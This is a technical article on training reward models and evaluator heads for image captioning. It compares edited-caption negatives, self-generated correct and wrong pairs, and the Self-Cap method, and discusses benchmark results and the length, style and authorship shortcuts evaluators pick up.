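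Li and colleagues tested the heads on benchmarks in which each question has a better and a worse response, mostly written by models. On VL-RewardBench, the smallest model scored 56.9% when it judged responses by their probability and 66.9% with the trained head. The largest model reached 72.4%, ahead of the 65.8% reported for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. So training on edited captions helped the heads judge real responses.

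Li and colleagues trained the whole model using only captions of other images as negatives, and this clearly didn't help. The model reached 99% accuracy on the training task but only 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, just below the untrained model's 56.3%. That gap is far too small to show harm. Li and colleagues attribute the result to shortcuts based on length and style. The same kind of training with edits of the same caption as negatives reached 58.2%, which is only slightly better. The stronger results came from training the head alone.

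The difficulty of the edits made surprisingly little difference. The next table compares negatives in which the program changed one word, three words, or every word it could.

| Words changed | Held-out edited captions | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 67.3% | 70.9% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| All (13.6 on average) | 99.6% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

Accuracy on edited captions rose by almost 18 points, while accuracy on real responses hardly changed.

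The benchmark totals can mislead too. In the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the two-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the eight-billion-parameter version 18.7%, although the edits were of the same kind. The smaller model's head tended to prefer short responses, while the larger model's head tended to prefer long ones. The negatives were about 5% shorter than the originals on average, and nothing in the training prevented either preference. Li and colleagues therefore leave this category out when they compare heads.

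### Equal scores, different evaluators

Two heads with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. Li and colleagues ranked the edited captions by how much each edit lowered CLIP's similarity score, then trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. On five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the first head scored 60.3% and the second 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions, which test whether the evaluator rates the response without invented details higher, the first scored 78.4% and the second 72.0%. The second did better on the benchmark's reasoning questions, scoring 63.4% to the first's 56.8%.

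The 6.4-point gap on hallucination is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample of 749 test questions, and a similar experiment with a larger model gave a 4.4-point gap in the same direction. But the comparison is largely between edits near the start of a long caption and edits further on, so the two groups may not differ mainly in how visible the error is. For 43% of the captions, the edit came after CLIP's 77-token limit, so the similarity didn't change at all. The quarter with the smallest drops comes from these captions.

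In either case, a developer who looked only at the first benchmark would consider the heads interchangeable.

### Choosing among a captioner's own captions

Developers often use an evaluator to choose the best of several outputs. To test this use, Li and colleagues had two sizes of Qwen3-VL write 16 captions for each of 1,000 COCO images. They measured the chosen captions with CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with those recorded for the image. Here, CHAIR is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object.

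Averaged over the two captioners and two sets of images, the eight-billion-parameter head trained on edited captions gave 40%, and a random choice gave 39%. The caption that each model writes when it always takes the most probable next word gave 37%. A perfect choice would have given 8%.

The head had learned its training task. When Li and colleagues added copies with a single error to the sets of 16, every evaluator they tested scored the original above its damaged copy at least 93% of the time. When an edit left the caption true, the smaller head scored the original higher only 51% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting edits, unlike the models that Kamath and colleagues found to be oversensitive.

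Real captions differ from one another in much more than one word. A planted error lowered the score by 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a set, and differences in content, wording or length could easily change the score by more than that. A head can score "blue fence" below "red fence" in the same caption and still fail to pick the most accurate of 16 separate captions.

Li and colleagues then replaced the edited captions with the models' own errors. They paired a correct output with a wrong one from each set of 16 outputs for the same prompt. They used CHAIR to label the captions and an answer key to label responses to image-based questions in mathematics and many other academic subjects. Only 30% of the resulting 3,462 pairs were captions.

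The new head lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object to about 32%, which is 5.1 points below the share for the most-probable-word captions. Some of the training pairs came from the same sets of captions that the head later chose from, so a fairer figure is the 4.1-point reduction (95% interval 1.1 to 6.9) that Li and colleagues measured on 500 images whose captions they had left out of the training.

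CHAIR both labelled the training captions and measured the result, so the improvement is certain only for errors that CHAIR can detect. CHAIR doesn't detect wrong colours or positions, and it doesn't reward detail. A caption that names only a giraffe and a field gets a perfect score even if the picture shows much more. Li and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the chosen captions are more accurate in general, or equally informative.

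On VL-RewardBench, the new head scored 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced. Even on the hallucination questions, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. This is consistent with the new head's training, which taught it to separate one model's successes from its failures. The benchmark compares responses by other models, with errors that annotators selected, and those comparisons are closer to the planted edits. Most of the new head's training pairs also came from questions with a fixed answer, which may explain part of the loss.

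A similar experiment with generated pictures gave similar results. Each prompt had twelve pictures, and an object detector checked whether they contained the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. A head trained on edited captions chose correct pictures 6.5 points less often than random choice, while a head trained on 3,000 pairs of correct and wrong generated pictures chose them 5.4 points more often.

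Better selection hasn't yet led to a clearly better captioner. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-VL to prefer one caption in each pair of its own outputs. With verified pairs, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell by about three percentage points, but it fell just as much when the preferred caption was chosen at random. The share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with verified pairs, but only to 8.2% with random pairs.

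### Self-Cap

Moratelli and colleagues use a captioner's errors for a different purpose. Their method, Self-Cap, trains a reward that doesn't produce the repetitive captions that result from rewarding CLIPScore alone. It has three steps:

1. **Degrade two captioners.** One copy of a captioner trains with CLIPScore as its reward and another with PAC-S. Both soon write bad captions, with endings such as "in the living room area area".
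2. **Train the reward.** For each COCO image, the human caption is the correct example and the two degraded captions are negatives. CLIP trains on them with its usual contrastive loss, choosing among 3*N* captions for each of the *N* images in a batch.
3. **Train the final captioner.** The adjusted CLIP now supplies the reward.

The captioner's CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) was 1.1 with the original CLIPScore as the reward, 40.7 with the original PAC-S, and 81.4 with Self-Cap. The number of repeated words per caption was 11.2 with CLIPScore, 5.1 with PAC-S, and 2.6 with Self-Cap. The improvement also held on three other image collections. A captioner trained directly on CIDEr scored far higher on that measure (129.0), but its captions were less specific. A search with CLIP found the right image first for 25.7% of its captions, compared with 47.1% of those from the captioner trained with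 Self-Cap.

Moratelli and colleagues also compared these negatives with rule-made ones. Their rules repeat or remove words, swap two words, or replace a word with a random one, much as UMIC's do.

| Negatives for training the reward | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Rule-made | 41.2 |
| From the CLIPScore captioner | 57.3 |
| From the PAC-S captioner | 78.9 |
| From both captioners | 81.4 |
| From both captioners, plus rule-made | 60.4 |

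Rule-made negatives gave about the same result as the ordinary PAC-S reward, which uses no altered captions, and adding them to the captioners' output made the result worse. The rules were meant to imitate the degraded captions but evidently left out something important, perhaps piled-up phrases such as "in the background of a home area setting".

Rule-made negatives can still help against repetition. With Cho and colleagues' separate grammar reward, which learned from captions corrupted by rules, captioning reached a CIDEr of 71.0, close to Self-Cap's 72.0 with the same image encoder.

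### Who wrote the caption

People wrote all of Self-Cap's correct captions and machines wrote all its negatives, so the reward can learn to recognise human writing instead of good captions, as Cui and colleagues' classifier did. Li and colleagues tried a similar pairing, using human captions as the correct examples and Qwen3-VL's captions of the same images as the wrong ones. The resulting head scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The next table compares it with their other heads. The last column gives the share of chosen captions that mention an object absent from the image, which was 39% when captions were chosen at random.

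| Correct example | Wrong example | Same author? | Absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human caption | The same caption, edited | yes | 40% |
| Model's caption | The same caption, edited | yes | about as for a random choice |
| Human caption | Model's caption | no | 42% |
| Model's correct output | The same model's wrong output | yes | 32% |

The second row shows that starting from a model's captions isn't enough if a program still plants the errors. The third row contains some real errors, but the difference in authorship obscures them. All of the model's captions are labelled wrong, though many are accurate, and the easiest way to tell them from the captions labelled right is by style or length. This doesn't help when both responses in a test come from models, and here it favoured the worse response.

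Self-Cap probably avoids this failure for two reasons. First, its negatives are so bad that recognising machine captions is largely the same task as recognising bad ones, which isn't true of Qwen3-VL's fluent captions. Second, CIDEr measures similarity to human captions, so a reward that favours COCO's style raises the score even if it judges accuracy no better. Human ratings of the captions would have helped to separate style from quality, but Moratelli and colleagues didn't collect any.

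Pairing a model's correct output with its own wrong output for the same prompt removes the authorship cue, because both outputs come from the same model and usually have much the same style. Combining outputs from several models without such pairing doesn't remove the cue. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 68% of the smallest model's summaries were inconsistent with the article, compared with 14% of the largest model's, so an evaluator could lower its loss just by recognising which model produced a summary.

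Even when the same captioner writes every caption, wrong captions can differ from correct ones in more than accuracy. Suppose each object the captioner mentions has a 5% chance of being absent from the image, independently of the others. A caption with five objects is then free of such errors 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and one with ten objects only 60% (0.95¹⁰). Correct captions will therefore mention fewer objects on average, and an evaluator trained on these captions may learn to prefer those with fewer objects. To prevent this, a developer could pair correct and wrong captions that mention the same number of objects.
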